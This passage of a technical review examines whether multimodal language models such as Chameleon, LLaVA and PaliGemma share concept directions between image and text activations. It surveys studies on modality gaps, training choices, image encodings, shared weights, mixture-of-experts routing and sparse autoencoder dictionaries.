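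Wybitul and colleagues point out that their method can demonstrate alignment but can't prove its absence, because the optimisation may fail to find a suitable picture. They also measured only similarity and didn't test whether the matching directions affect Gemma's answers. They suggest trying the method on Chameleon, where a positive result would show that image and text activations can have matching concept directions despite a wide gap between them. The method would need adjusting, because a small change in a pixel usually leaves Chameleon's image codes unchanged.

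### Regions that contain both images and text

The worked examples have one gap and one concept direction, but a real model could mix images and text for some concepts and separate them for others. Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, look for such local mixing in two adapter-based models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Their method divides a layer's activations into 8,192 neighbourhoods, each with its own centre and ten directions of variation:

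x = μ(k) + W(k) · z + noise

Here μ(k) is the centre of neighbourhood k, the columns of W(k) are its ten directions, and z gives a token's position along them. The researchers train the method on similar numbers of image and text tokens. They call a neighbourhood mixed if neither modality makes up 80% or more of its tokens.

| Model | Earlier layer | Middle layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
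| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 (layer 8) | 55 (layer 16) | 472 (layer 29) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 464 (layer 9) | 61 (layer 18) | 128 (layer 27) |

LLaVA mixes the modalities gradually, whereas Qwen3-VL mixes them early, separates them again and then mixes them slightly towards the end. Qwen3-VL also adds information from its vision encoder at several early layers, which may explain the early mixing. Some mixed neighbourhoods have a clear subject, such as one in Qwen3-VL that contains pictures of polar bears and text about them. Even where they are most common, mixed neighbourhoods make up less than 6% of the total, so the two modalities mostly remain apart in both models.

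Kachko and colleagues then tested whether moving activations towards the centre of a neighbourhood changes what the model writes:

x → (1 − α) · x + α · μ(k)

Researchers gave LLaVA a plain grey image, asked for a description, and moved the image tokens towards the centre of a chosen neighbourhood at layer 8, where no neighbourhood is mixed. Another language model gave each description a combined score from 0 to 2 for its fluency and its match to the neighbourhood's concept. For each neighbourhood, the researchers kept the best score from 15 values of α. The median was 1.307 for neighbourhoods made up mostly of images and 1.244 for those made up mostly of text. When they moved text tokens towards image neighbourhoods instead, the score was 0.921.

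Replacing part of an activation from one modality with an activation from the other can therefore influence LLaVA, even where the two lie in entirely separate neighbourhoods. But as with Chameleon's colours, the intervention also moves the token towards the other modality's region, so LLaVA might process the altered image token as text even if the two modalities share no direction. The grey image also contains little that could compete with the new concept.

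One of the comparison methods is closer to a test of a shared direction. It takes the average difference in activations between sentences about a concept and neutral sentences, and adds that difference to the model's activations. At LLaVA's image tokens in layer 8, with concepts from image neighbourhoods, it scored 0.094. A direction found in text may have little effect on images at that depth, or the method may be a weak way to change the model's output, since it also did badly in the study's human evaluation, with a median of 0.30 across all conditions.

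The retrieval tests show how much raw cosine similarity can miss. For each of 1,000 ImageNet categories, Kachko and colleagues compared a photograph, an image of the category's written name, and the name as text. In several tests at the middle layers, the item with the highest raw cosine similarity was the correct match less than 1% of the time. When they described each activation by its neighbourhoods and its position within them, accuracy was above 27%, compared with 0.1% by chance. They did not compare this method with mean-centring, which is simpler, so we don't know how much of the improvement mean-centring would have achieved.

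### How much meaning tokens have when they arrive

All these comparisons take image and text activations from the same layer, which may not be the right match. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) propose in *Process then Retrieve* that image tokens in adapter-based models are already rich in meaning when they enter the language model, because a vision encoder has processed them. In their account, text tokens build up their meaning over the early layers and retrieve information from the image only later. An image token at the first layer might then correspond to a text token several layers later.

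The study mostly concerns PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers in its language model, and uses only 100 to 200 images. At the input, the nearest neighbours of words such as "car" and "ocean" were mainly variants of the same word, with few true synonyms, while those of an image patch showing blueberries were visually related patches. This supports the proposal, although the researchers picked the patches by hand. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence that image tokens already carry information about objects, colours and written text before the language model processes them, and that they align better with its middle layers than with its first.

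Shanbhag and colleagues also found that PaliGemma's image tokens change little from one layer to the next until about layer 10. But they measured this with cosine similarity, which a large component common to every token would keep high even if the information about the concept changed. In a patching test, they copied activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17. Replacing the image activations barely changed the output probabilities (a divergence of 0.20), while replacing the text activations changed them far more (34.23).

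That contrast is weaker than it looks. In the last layers, little information can still pass from the altered image tokens to the text tokens, so the effect would be small even if the image activations had changed a great deal by then. The text activations include the one from which PaliGemma predicts its answer, so overwriting them is bound to be disruptive.

In the study's final test, the researchers replaced some image tokens at the input with the most similar words from the caption, and attention to those positions increased. They conclude that the model attends more to tokens whose meaning is less complete. Another possible explanation is that the text tokens attend more to a word simply because its vector lies on the text side of the modality gap.

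If the proposal is right, image tokens in native models without a pretrained encoder should start with little meaning and acquire it inside the transformer, as text tokens do. Image and text activations might then be easier to compare at the same layer than in an adapter-based model. Shanbhag and colleagues tested only adapter-based models and acknowledge that their findings may not extend to unified ones.

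The layer-by-layer measurements by Serra and colleagues fit part of this prediction. Information about the animal rises sharply at the end-of-image token after the first few layers in Chameleon-7B and Emu3. In the 34-billion-parameter Chameleon, that token's neighbourhood overlap exceeds 0.4 only after layer 16. The image tokens don't show the same pattern, perhaps because Chameleon and Emu3 also learn to predict image codes. A native model that reads images but generates only text would be a better test.

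## Which design choice causes the separation

Chameleon and Emu3 keep images and text separate in every layer, while the other four models in the study mix them to some degree. Chameleon and Emu3 were both trained from scratch, but they also have other things in common.

### Six models compared

Serra and colleagues suspect that generating images as well as text, training from scratch, and encoding images as low-level codes all contribute to the separation. The table shows which of these apply to each model.

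| Model | Pretrained language model | When images enter | Encoding of input images | Generates images | Image and text in later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | None | From the start | Discrete codes from a VQ-GAN | Yes | Separate |
| Emu3 | None | From the start | Discrete codes from a VQ-GAN | Yes | Separate |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-7B | After text-only pretraining | Vectors from SigLIP | No | Partly mixed |
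| Pixtral | Mistral Nemo 12B | After text-only pretraining | Vectors from Pixtral-ViT | No | Partly mixed |
| Janus | DeepSeek-LLM-1.3B | After text-only pretraining | Vectors from SigLIP | Yes | Partly mixed |
| VILA-U | LLaMA-2-7B | After text-only pretraining | Discrete codes built on text-aligned features | Yes | Partly mixed |

Chameleon and Emu3 differ from LLaVA and Pixtral in every column, so comparing these four models alone can't show which difference causes the separation. Like Chameleon, Janus and VILA-U learn to predict images as well as words, but their image and text activations grow more similar with depth, and blocking the text's attention to the end-of-image token barely affects either model. Learning to generate images is therefore not enough to cause the separation. Using discrete codes isn't enough either, since VILA-U also uses them.

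Janus is the weaker control because it has separate pathways for reading and generating images, so it does not learn to predict the SigLIP vectors it uses to read them. VILA-U uses the same kind of code for both tasks, but its codes already contain information that matches text, so predicting the next code may be more like predicting a word than it is in Chameleon.

Janus also helps explain the narrow gate. Its end-of-image token strongly encodes the animal in a photograph from the earliest layers, yet Janus does just as well when the text can't attend to that token. A model can have a good summary of the picture at one token without depending on it, as long as the text can also use the image tokens directly.

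Image generation could still be necessary for the separation, because both models with separate regions generate images. Several explanations fit all six models: training from scratch, low-level image codes, both together, or any of these combined with image generation. Training from scratch and low-level codes always occur together in this study, so it can't separate their effects.

### Learning to predict images

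A more direct way to test the effect of image generation is to remove it from training and keep everything else the same. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models*. They started from Qwen3, a pretrained text model, added the codes of an image tokenizer to its vocabulary, and continued training on plain text, captioning and image generation. They then measured the loss on new examples of each task.

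Changing only the image tokenizer changed the loss on plain text. With two versions of a tokenizer called UniTok, the smallest model had text losses of 2.883 and 2.873. Researchers often convert this kind of loss into perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The two losses correspond to perplexities of about 17.9 and 17.7, a difference of 1%.

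Li and colleagues then reversed the image-generation examples, so that the model read each picture and predicted its caption. This largely eliminated the difference in text loss. Since the pictures were still in the training data, the interference with text came from predicting image codes rather than reading them.

This fits the idea that generating images puts its own demands on a model. But the effect is small, and a change in text loss doesn't show where image and text activations lie. The effect also occurred in models that started from a pretrained language model, like those in which Serra and colleagues found partial mixing.

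Some of the apparent competition between images and text may be between captions and other text. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 520 billion tokens of text and a similar amount of visual data. A model trained on text and uncaptioned video had slightly better perplexity on web text than one trained on the text alone, even though it was also learning to generate video frames. Adding captioned images gave the worst perplexity of the mixtures they compared. They suspect that the captions are responsible, because they differ from ordinary web text.

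*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* instead found that adding video slightly raised text perplexity, by 0.052 in runs of 100 billion tokens. Adding natural photographs raised it by 0.075. The two studies used different video collections, and the runs by Tong and colleagues were about ten times longer. With effects this small, either difference could reverse the result.

### Low-level and high-level encodings

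If low-level codes keep images and text apart, encodings that carry more meaning should bring them together. The studies that vary the encoding report loss, benchmark scores and how much one modality helps the other, but they don't measure the modality gap or test for shared features.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* compares four image encodings in models trained from scratch on half text and half images. In one series of runs, the text was ordinary web pages and each image was a single solid colour. Compared with training on the same amount of text alone, adding the images lowered text perplexity by 0.266 with raw pixels, by 0.211 with SigLIP-2 vectors, and by only 0.024 when the model used SigLIP-2 to read images and a different encoding to generate them. Discrete codes from UniTok also lowered perplexity.

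A second series used real photographs and text in which each word was one letter repeated a few times. With raw pixels, the loss on generating images fell by 2.19% when the model had a text prompt and by 2.82% when it didn't. The figures for the split encoding were almost the same.

The researchers conclude that images don't need a text-aligned encoding for the two modalities to help each other. Raw pixels even improved text the most, whereas we would expect the opposite if low-level image input hurt text. But an image of solid red contains almost nothing that a web page describes, so the improvement in these runs didn't come from features for dogs or streets that the model had learned from pictures.

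The study's experiments with real captions are more relevant. The researchers had found that adding text to a fixed amount of image data improves a model's visual scores, and they repeated the experiment with the other three encodings. Scores improved with all three, including raw pixels. A model trained from scratch on low-level input can therefore still use something it learns from text to process images. That could be shared features or a more general skill, such as combining information from distant tokens.

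Tong and colleagues tested raw pixels and a wider range of encoders. Some encoders were trained with captions and some on images alone, while others were variational autoencoders, which compress an image while preserving its visible detail. Text perplexity stayed close to that of a text-only model in every case, and was lowest with raw pixels. Encoders that capture meaning did better than the autoencoders at answering questions about images, but raw pixels were not far behind, so a transformer can apparently make up for much of what a low-level encoding leaves out.

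Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that image encoding affects the link between images and text. They compared two UniTok tokenizers, one trained only to reconstruct images and the other also trained to match images with their captions, as CLIP is. The second reconstructed images less accurately, but the unified model built on it had a lower captioning loss (1.655 against 1.670) and a higher VQAv2 score (61.28 against 57.21). Chance is unlikely to explain the four-point gap, because repeating the training with a new random seed changed VQAv2 scores by less than 1% in a check with a different tokenizer.

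The lower captioning loss came mainly from words for visible objects. Colour words improved much less, as did common words such as "the". To find out why, the researchers calculated how strongly each image code is associated with each word:

PMI(code, word) = log [P(code, word) / (P(code) · P(word))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if a code and a word occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they occur together more often. PMI between codes and object words was higher with the caption-trained tokenizer. Its codes behave a little more like words, so the transformer has less to compute before it can name an object.

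When Li and colleagues removed image prediction from training, the difference in text loss disappeared but the captioning advantage remained. The encoding therefore affects captioning whether or not the model also generates images.

This makes image encoding a more plausible cause of the separation, though PMI is calculated from the codes and captions in a dataset before any transformer processes them. Nobody has checked whether the caption-trained tokenizer also narrows the gap inside the model. All the models in this comparison started from Qwen3, so the comparison also can't show how much the encoding matters in a model trained from scratch.

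### A separate encoder is not a late start

Most models that add images late in training also have a separate vision encoder, so these two choices are easy to confuse. Shukor and colleagues separate them by training both late-fusion models, which have a separate vision encoder, and early-fusion models, which don't, from scratch on images and text together.

The two kinds performed about equally. Shukor and colleagues estimated how the loss L falls as the training computation C grows:

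early fusion: L ∝ C^(−0.0492)

late fusion: L ∝ C^(−0.0494)

The exponents for early and late fusion are almost identical. Early fusion had a slight advantage in small models, but this faded as the models grew. After fine-tuning on instructions about images, early-fusion models with about 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6% on five question-answering tests, compared with 46.8% for late-fusion models of about the same size.

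A separate image encoder therefore brings no clear benefit when the whole model trains from scratch. LLaVA's encoder, by contrast, had already learned from captions before LLaVA's training began. The mixing of image and text activations in LLaVA may therefore depend less on having a separate encoder than on what that encoder learned beforehand. However, models that perform equally well may still have different features, and Shukor and colleagues didn't compare the activations of their two kinds of model.

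Shukor and colleagues also came close to isolating training history by training their early-fusion design twice, once from random weights and once from DCLM-1B, a language model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text. The pretrained version began with a large advantage. The model trained from scratch caught up on image captions after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens, but it may need as many as 1 trillion to catch up on plain text and on documents that mix text with images.

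Text pretraining gives a model a brief head start on captions. The versions with and without it could reach the same caption loss using different features, and the loss wouldn't show the difference. The pretrained version could fit images into features it had learned from text, while the other could build new features for them.

GLM-5.2 and *Gestalt* also provide conflicting evidence about the role of training history. The mixing in GLM-5.2's frozen layers suggests that text pretraining encourages image and text to share features. But if the model in *Gestalt* was trained from scratch, its partial overlap means that training from scratch isn't enough to produce Chameleon's complete separation.

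### Shared and separate weights

Chameleon has complete separation between image and text features, but separate weights can't explain why it differs from LLaVA. All six models in the table process image and text tokens with the same transformer weights.

To see why weights and features can come apart, it helps to write the output of a feed-forward network as a sum over its neurons:

output = Σ a(i) · w(i)

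Here a(i) is how strongly neuron i responds to the current token, and w(i) is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. If image tokens and text tokens have separate feed-forward networks, no neuron in either network can respond to both, so there can't be a "dog" neuron shared by pictures and words.

Separate image and text networks can still share a "dog" direction, since a neuron in each network can have a vector w that points the same way. If attention is shared, training should favor aligning these vectors, because the same attention weights can then pick up "dog" from either kind of token instead of having to learn to handle two directions.

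Shared weights don't guarantee common neurons either. In the first worked example in the previous section, an image token was (3, 0, c) and a text token was (0, 3, c), with c = 1 for "dog" and c = −1 for "bicycle". Suppose a neuron in a shared network computes

a = ReLU(x1 + x3 − 3)

where x1 and x3 are the first and third numbers. For a dog image, a = 1. For a bicycle image, a dog text or a bicycle text, the sum is negative and a = 0. The neuron responds only to pictures of dogs, although text tokens pass through it too and represent "dog" along the same direction. A neuron that computes ReLU(x3) would respond to both. A shared network can contain neurons of either type.

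*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tests how sharing components between image and text affects performance. The researchers trained five versions of one network, each with a different set of components split into an image copy and a text copy. They compared these versions with models trained on only one modality, so negative numbers in the table mean joint training helped.

| Components with separate copies | Change in text perplexity | Change in image-generation loss |
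|---|---|---|
| None | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Feed-forward networks | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Feed-forward networks and attention | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| Feed-forward networks and final normalization | Smaller improvement than with feed-forward networks alone | Smaller improvement than with feed-forward networks alone |
| All three | Close to zero | Close to zero |

Training on images makes a model worse at text, and vice versa, if the two share all of the model's parameters, but the effect is positive in both directions if they share attention and have separate feed-forward networks. The researchers infer that the benefit comes from sharing attention and the harm from sharing feed-forward networks.

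This experiment used artificial data to make the differences between versions as large as possible. The researchers describe the data as solid-colour images and text made of repeated letters, but each column probably combines one real kind of data with one artificial kind. This is because the improvements for separate feed-forward networks, 0.211 and 0.0168, match those they report elsewhere for web text paired with solid colours and for photographs paired with repeated letters. With web text and real photographs, the same design made text perplexity 0.075 worse than training on text alone, so separate feed-forward networks evidently don't remove all competition when both kinds of data are realistic.

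The version with separate feed-forward networks also has more parameters, 2.3 billion compared with 1.5 billion when everything is shared, although each token still passes through only 1.5 billion. A fairer comparison would include a shared network with 2.3 billion parameters. But limited capacity seems an unlikely explanation for the damage to text in the shared version, since solid colours take very little capacity to learn. The damage may come partly from the training procedure, which gives the image loss three times the weight of the text loss.

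The effect of separating attention is also hard to interpret because image and text tokens in that version have different attention weights and can't attend to each other. Either change could explain the smaller improvement. Liang and colleagues gave each modality its own attention weights but still let tokens attend across the whole sequence, and their model performed well, so separate weights may not be the harmful change.

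Tong and colleagues compared shared and separate feed-forward networks on realistic data. Using separate networks lowered text perplexity and improved both image generation and answers to questions about images. This supports the result from the artificial data, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both studies come from Meta's research laboratory and use nearly the same network, with the same difference in size between the two versions.

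None of these experiments tested for directions common to image and text. The improvement from shared attention is consistent with image and text tokens using the residual stream in compatible ways. The harm from shared feed-forward networks is too, if the two modalities need different steps to reach the same representation. But shared attention could also help because the model learns general patterns that don't depend on particular concepts, such as attending to nearby tokens.

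### What experts learn to specialise in

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small learned component called a router chooses which of a layer's feed-forward networks, or experts, process each token. Training can therefore determine how far the model separates images from text, and researchers can count the image and text tokens each expert receives.

Shukor and colleagues trained early-fusion models from scratch with eight experts per layer and a learned router that sends each token to one of them. The router has no built-in rule for images or text. For comparison, they trained models with a fixed rule that sends image tokens to one network and text tokens to another. The models with the learned router did clearly better on captions and on documents that mix text with images. Some of their advantage may come from having more weights, since the fixed-rule models appear to have had only two networks.

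To measure specialisation, they took the share p of an expert's tokens that come from images and calculated

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

specialisation = average over experts of 1 − H(p)

An expert that receives only one modality scores 1, and an expert that receives equal amounts of both scores 0. With a 90 to 10 split, the score is 0.53.

In a model with 1 billion active parameters, specialisation was highest in the early layers, fell towards the middle and rose again at the end. Shukor and colleagues expected this pattern, because middle layers should contain more abstract features that apply to both modalities. Early layers have to process two different kinds of input, raw image patches and words. The last layers prepare the next word, and these models don't predict images, which may explain why text tokens need different processing there.

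This is the best sign so far that a model trained from scratch on low-level input can bring its representations of images and text closer together in its middle layers. In Chameleon, by contrast, the gap between them is equally wide in every layer. The two models differ in whether they generate images and whether they use discrete codes, and either difference could contribute to the contrast.

But an expert contains many neurons, and image and text tokens that go to the same expert can activate different ones. Two experts can also write the same direction into the residual stream, as the sum over neurons shows. Serra and colleagues measured distances between activations, whereas the specialisation score measures which weights process them, so image and text activations could be far apart even if the same experts process both.

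Tong and colleagues also report that experts come to specialise by modality without a rule requiring it, and that some processing remains common to both. The largest models in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* combine the two approaches. Each token uses 16 of 256 experts, with one place reserved for text, one reserved for images, and the other 14 left to the router. With the same data, this model scored 41.42 on visual understanding, compared with 40.49 for a model without experts. However, it has 13.5 billion parameters in total, compared with 3.5 billion for the model without experts, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of letting experts specialise.

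### Combinations that researchers could still measure

Training history and image encoding each have two main options, which gives four combinations. Serra and colleagues measured separation in only two of them, but models with the other two exist.

| | Low-level image encoding | Higher-level image encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | Chameleon and Emu3: separate | Models in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* and by Tong and colleagues: gap not measured |
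| Started from a language model | Qwen3-8B with Chameleon's tokenizer, by Li and colleagues: gap not measured | LLaVA, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U: partly mixed |

The model in the lower left is the most useful for finding what causes the separation. It uses Chameleon's image codes and generates images, but it started from a pretrained language model. Li and colleagues trained it to check that their method works, and its score of 67.3 on VQAv2 shows that it can use information from images. If its image and text activations stayed apart in every layer, the low-level codes would be the likely cause, perhaps together with image generation. If they mixed as they do in VILA-U, training history would be the better explanation.

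Li and colleagues' setup doesn't match Chameleon's exactly. When an image comes before its caption, they compute the loss only on the caption, so the image tokens don't have to predict the next image code. This removes one possible reason for the model to rely on the end-of-image token. If the model shows little separation, a second run that includes the image codes in the loss would therefore be needed.

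The models in the upper right are less suitable because most of them have separate feed-forward networks for images and text. The Meta study's 3.5-billion-parameter model without experts avoids this problem because it shares its weights between modalities. It was also trained from scratch and takes SigLIP-2 vectors as input. If it kept images and text apart, low-level codes could not be necessary for the separation.

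Shukor and colleagues trained one model from random weights and another from DCLM-1B. Comparing them would test the effect of training history alone, because both take raw patches as input, use the same network and generate only text. However, the pretrained model has been trained on over 2 trillion more tokens of text, so differences between the two may reflect how much each has learned. Comparing checkpoints with equal caption loss would reduce that problem. Intervening on a single direction in each model could then show whether the one that started from text makes more use of its text features when it processes an image.

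## Whether features learned from text also describe images

If a language model reuses its text features for images, it should represent a picture of a dog with directions it also uses for sentences. A sparse autoencoder trained only on text learns a dictionary of these directions, which should then also describe the model's image tokens. If a native model keeps separate features for images, a dictionary trained on its text would describe its image tokens poorly.

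*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on Claude in which a dictionary trained only on text contained features that also respond to images, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But these few examples don't show how much of an image such a dictionary can describe, or whether that depends on how the model was trained.

### Running a text dictionary on image tokens

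Researchers first record the residual stream at one layer while the model processes ordinary text, and train a sparse autoencoder on those activations. They then run the autoencoder, without further training, on the activations at image tokens. For each activation x it produces a reconstruction x̂, and the researchers calculate

error = average over image tokens of ‖x − x̂‖²

active share = average number of active entries per image token / dictionary size

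The reconstruction error and the number of active entries need to be read together. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, any 4,096 independent directions can be combined to give any activation, so a large dictionary could reconstruct an image token well by activating thousands of unrelated entries. If few entries are active but the error is large, the dictionary has missed most of what the token contains. If the model reuses its text features for images, both numbers should be close to their values for text, and the names of the active entries should fit the picture.

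A fixed offset between modalities can make a dictionary fail this test even when images and text share every concept. In the first worked example above, a text token was (0, 3, c) and an image token was (3, 0, c), with c = 1 for "dog" and c = −1 for "bicycle". A dictionary trained on this text needs only a constant vector, (0, 3, 0), and two entries, (0, 0, 1) for "dog" and (0, 0, −1) for "bicycle". On a dog image, it can activate the "dog" entry at exactly the right strength, but its reconstruction is (0, 3, 1):

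error of the dictionary = (3 − 0)² + (0 − 3)² + (1 − 1)² = 18

error of a vector of zeros = 3² + 0² + 1² = 10

The dictionary identifies the dog correctly, but its error is still larger than if it had output all zeros. Subtracting each modality's average before training and testing would reduce its error to 0.

An offset can also activate the wrong entries. The first number is 0 for every text token, so training on text doesn't affect how an entry responds to that number. Suppose the "dog" entry's strength is ReLU(x1 + x3), where x1 and x3 are the first and third numbers. This works perfectly on text, but gives 4 for a dog image and 2 for a bicycle image. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries, an unfamiliar offset could activate many at once.

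### The test in LLaVA-NeXT, Chameleon and Anole

*SAE-V* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the only dictionary study found so far that covers both routes. It used the adapter-based model LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the native model Chameleon-7B, and Anole-7B, a version of Chameleon-7B fine-tuned so that it can generate images again. For each model, it trained one dictionary on 100,000 samples from the Pile, a collection of text, and another on 100,000 samples from Obelics, a collection of web documents that mix text and images. The table gives the layer, the dictionary size and the average number of active features per token.

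| Model | Text-trained dictionary | Multimodal dictionary | Layer | Dictionary size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.5 | 192.5 | 16 | 65,536 |
| Chameleon-7B | 24,757.6 | 50.1 | 8 | 131,072 |
| Anole-7B | 62.1 | 50.1 | 8 | 131,072 |

The text-trained dictionary fails badly in Chameleon, where it no longer gives a sparse description. On an average token, 19% of its features are active, which is about six times the number of dimensions in the residual stream. In LLaVA-NeXT, it activates fewer features than the multimodal dictionary does. Lou and colleagues suggest that the extra features in the multimodal dictionary come from image tokens. If so, the text-trained dictionary may be leaving out visual detail that it has no features for, and its low count isn't evidence that it describes images well.

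The results from Anole are a strong reason not to conclude that native models share fewer features between images and text. Anole has the same training history as Chameleon apart from its fine-tuning, but its text-trained dictionary activates only 62.1 features. The multimodal dictionaries activate 50.1 features in both models, which suggests that the models' activations at layer 8 are very similar. The very high count in Chameleon may therefore have more to do with its particular text-trained dictionary than with native training.

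Lou and colleagues attribute it to image tokens that weren't in the dictionary's training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the text-trained dictionaries for Anole and LLaVA-NeXT had no image tokens in their training data either. An offset might activate thousands of entries in one dictionary and few in another, depending on the random weights each started with. Repeating the training with several random seeds would test this, but the study reports only one seed.

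The reconstruction results are more consistent. In both Chameleon and Anole, the text-trained dictionary does worse than setting every activation to zero. The paper defines its reconstruction loss as squared error, but it also reports relative gaps from the unaltered model, which can't be calculated from squared error because that model's error would be zero. Its charts therefore probably show how well each model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. If so, the dictionary's output disrupts the later layers more than zeroed activations do.

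We would expect this failure if Chameleon had separate features for images but also, as the worked example shows, if it had the same features in both modalities and a large offset between image and text activations. A large offset is likely, because Serra and colleagues found that image and text activations are nearly perpendicular throughout Chameleon. Testing the dictionaries on centred activations would help to distinguish the two explanations, but Lou and colleagues didn't do this.

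The choice of layers also favours LLaVA-NeXT. Layer 16 is about halfway through its network, where image and text activations in adapter-based models have begun to mix. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a related model, Kachko and colleagues found some mixing at layer 16 but none at layer 8, so a text dictionary might fail at layer 8 of LLaVA-NeXT too. Lou and colleagues say the differences in their settings didn't affect the results, but they don't report a test at matching layers.

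The multimodal dictionary's advantage isn't limited to images. Its loss was 38.3% of the text-trained dictionary's on the multimodal model, and 50.6% on a text-only language model. Since the text-trained dictionary does worse even without images, it must have some other weakness, perhaps because the Pile differs from the text in Obelics. Its performance on images therefore needs to be compared with its performance on text tokens.

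LLaVA-NeXT's language model started as Mistral-7B, and the study found that text-trained dictionaries from the two models gave almost the same loss on every task. Learning to process images therefore seems to have left most of the text features at this layer intact, though an average loss could hide changes to a small number of them.

### A language model's own dictionary

A better-controlled version of the test freezes the language model, so its text features can't change while an adapter learns to supply images. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2b-it. They trained only a linear adapter, first on 595,000 image-caption pairs and then on 665,000 examples of instructions about images. They could then use Gemma Scope, a published set of dictionaries trained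 on text for every layer of Gemma-2-2b.

The researchers measured reconstruction error and the share of active entries on 5,000 examples. They also made a text-only version of each example by replacing the picture with the answer to the question about it, and ran the dictionaries on those versions. This baseline, which *SAE-V* lacks, shows what a good score looks like for similar content.

They also tested whether the active entries describe the image. For each of 1,000 examples, they removed entries that were active on more than 5% of the images or more than 0.5% of the original text data. They took the three remaining entries that activated most strongly at any image token and gave their descriptions to GPT-4o, which judged whether at least one strongly matched a concept in the image.

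In the early layers, the text dictionaries fit image tokens poorly. Error and the share of active entries then fell, matches between descriptions and images rose steeply, and all three measures settled at around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that Gemma's layers gradually bring the images into the model's own feature space. The matches are the best evidence, because a falling error could just mean that image tokens had come to resemble text in some general way. However, Venhoff and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o finds a match when the image and the descriptions come from different examples.

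The frozen model is also fairly weak, scoring 39.58 on GQA, a test of visual question answering, compared with 62.0 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. A stronger adapter might produce vectors that fit the early layers better. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the late match doesn't occur in every language model. Its method adds a text dictionary's reconstruction error to the adapter's training loss, which pushes the image tokens towards combinations of text features.

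Other experiments on adapter-based models, such as those on Gemma 3 and GLM-5.2, found concepts in much earlier layers. These results are compatible with a late match in Gemma-2 because reconstruction error depends on the entire activation, including any offset and any visual detail that has no equivalent in text, so a "dog" direction can be present many layers before the rest of the activation resembles that of text.

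### How the dictionary changes when a model learns to see

Most adapter-based models don't freeze the language model, so its text features can change as it learns to process images. Two studies measure this change by taking a dictionary of features learned from text, continuing to train it on a multimodal model's activations, and comparing each feature's direction before and after.

Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, did this for LLaVA-MORE, which combines a CLIP encoder with Llama 3.1 8B. They started from published text dictionaries for Llama and used activations from 50,000 questions about photographs. In one version only text tokens counted towards the dictionary's training loss, in another only image tokens, and in a third both. A fourth version also used both but started from random weights. They measured the error relative to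 the variation in the activations:

FVU = average ‖x − x̂‖² / average ‖x − average x‖²

FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a dictionary that always returns the average.

| Tokens used in training | Starting point | Mean FVU | Training tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text dictionary | 0.005 | 3.2 |
| Image | Text dictionary | 0.037 | 28.4 |
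| Both | Text dictionary | 0.032 | 31.6 |
| Both | Random weights | 0.050 | 31.6 |

The last two rows differ only in their starting point. About 90% of their training tokens came from images, so the lower error in the third row suggests that text features are a useful starting point for describing images. But some of the advantage could come from starting with any well-trained dictionary of the right scale, whatever its entries represent.

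When only text tokens counted, the entries stayed close to their original directions in every layer. When only image tokens counted, entries in the early layers turned far from their original directions, while those in later layers stayed closer. The image result agrees with the late match in Gemma-2, although the studies share several authors and so aren't fully independent. Entries that are rarely active receive little training and may stay where they started, so similar directions alone don't prove that the model uses those entries for images.

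*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B. It used the dictionaries trained on text tokens to look for features that multimodal training had altered. A feature counted as adapted if its direction was among the 25% that had turned the most and its average squared activation on questions with images exceeded a small threshold. About 5% of features met both conditions in LLaVA-MORE, 20% in PaliGemma 2 and 13% in InternVL3.5-2B.

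These percentages don't mean that the remaining features are shared. The first condition always selects a quarter of the dictionary, however little the features have changed, so the result can never exceed 25%. The second condition, which the researchers call "visual energy", is measured at text tokens, as Naghashyar and colleagues explain, so it finds features that are active on the words of a question about a picture. These features may not be active on the picture itself.

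Some of the apparent adaptation could be random variation between training runs. In PaliGemma 2, a feature could count as adapted if the cosine between its old and new directions was below 0.881. When Batra and colleagues retrained the dictionaries for eight layers with a different random seed, about 16% of features had a cosine below 0.9 between the two runs. The ten features they studied most closely were more stable, with an average cosine of 0.98.

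The evidence that the model uses these ten features is stronger. The researchers looked for features that are more active when questions concern spatial relations, and that remain active when a neutral prompt replaces the question. They then removed one feature's direction, v, from the activations at text tokens in every layer:

y → y − (y · v) v, with ‖v‖ = 1

Removing these features from PaliGemma 2 lowered accuracy on questions about spatial relations by 12.3 points on average, but barely changed accuracy on general questions about images. Removing randomly selected features lowered spatial accuracy by 0.5 points. The drops would probably be smaller on a full test set, because the researchers tested each feature on the examples that activated it most strongly.

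These features carry information about the picture at text tokens, but the experiment doesn't show whether image and text share them. The researchers left the image tokens unchanged and didn't test spatial questions about written scenes. If removing the "above" direction also impaired answers to "The cup is above the plate. Which is lower?", the model would be using the same feature for spatial relations in images and in text.

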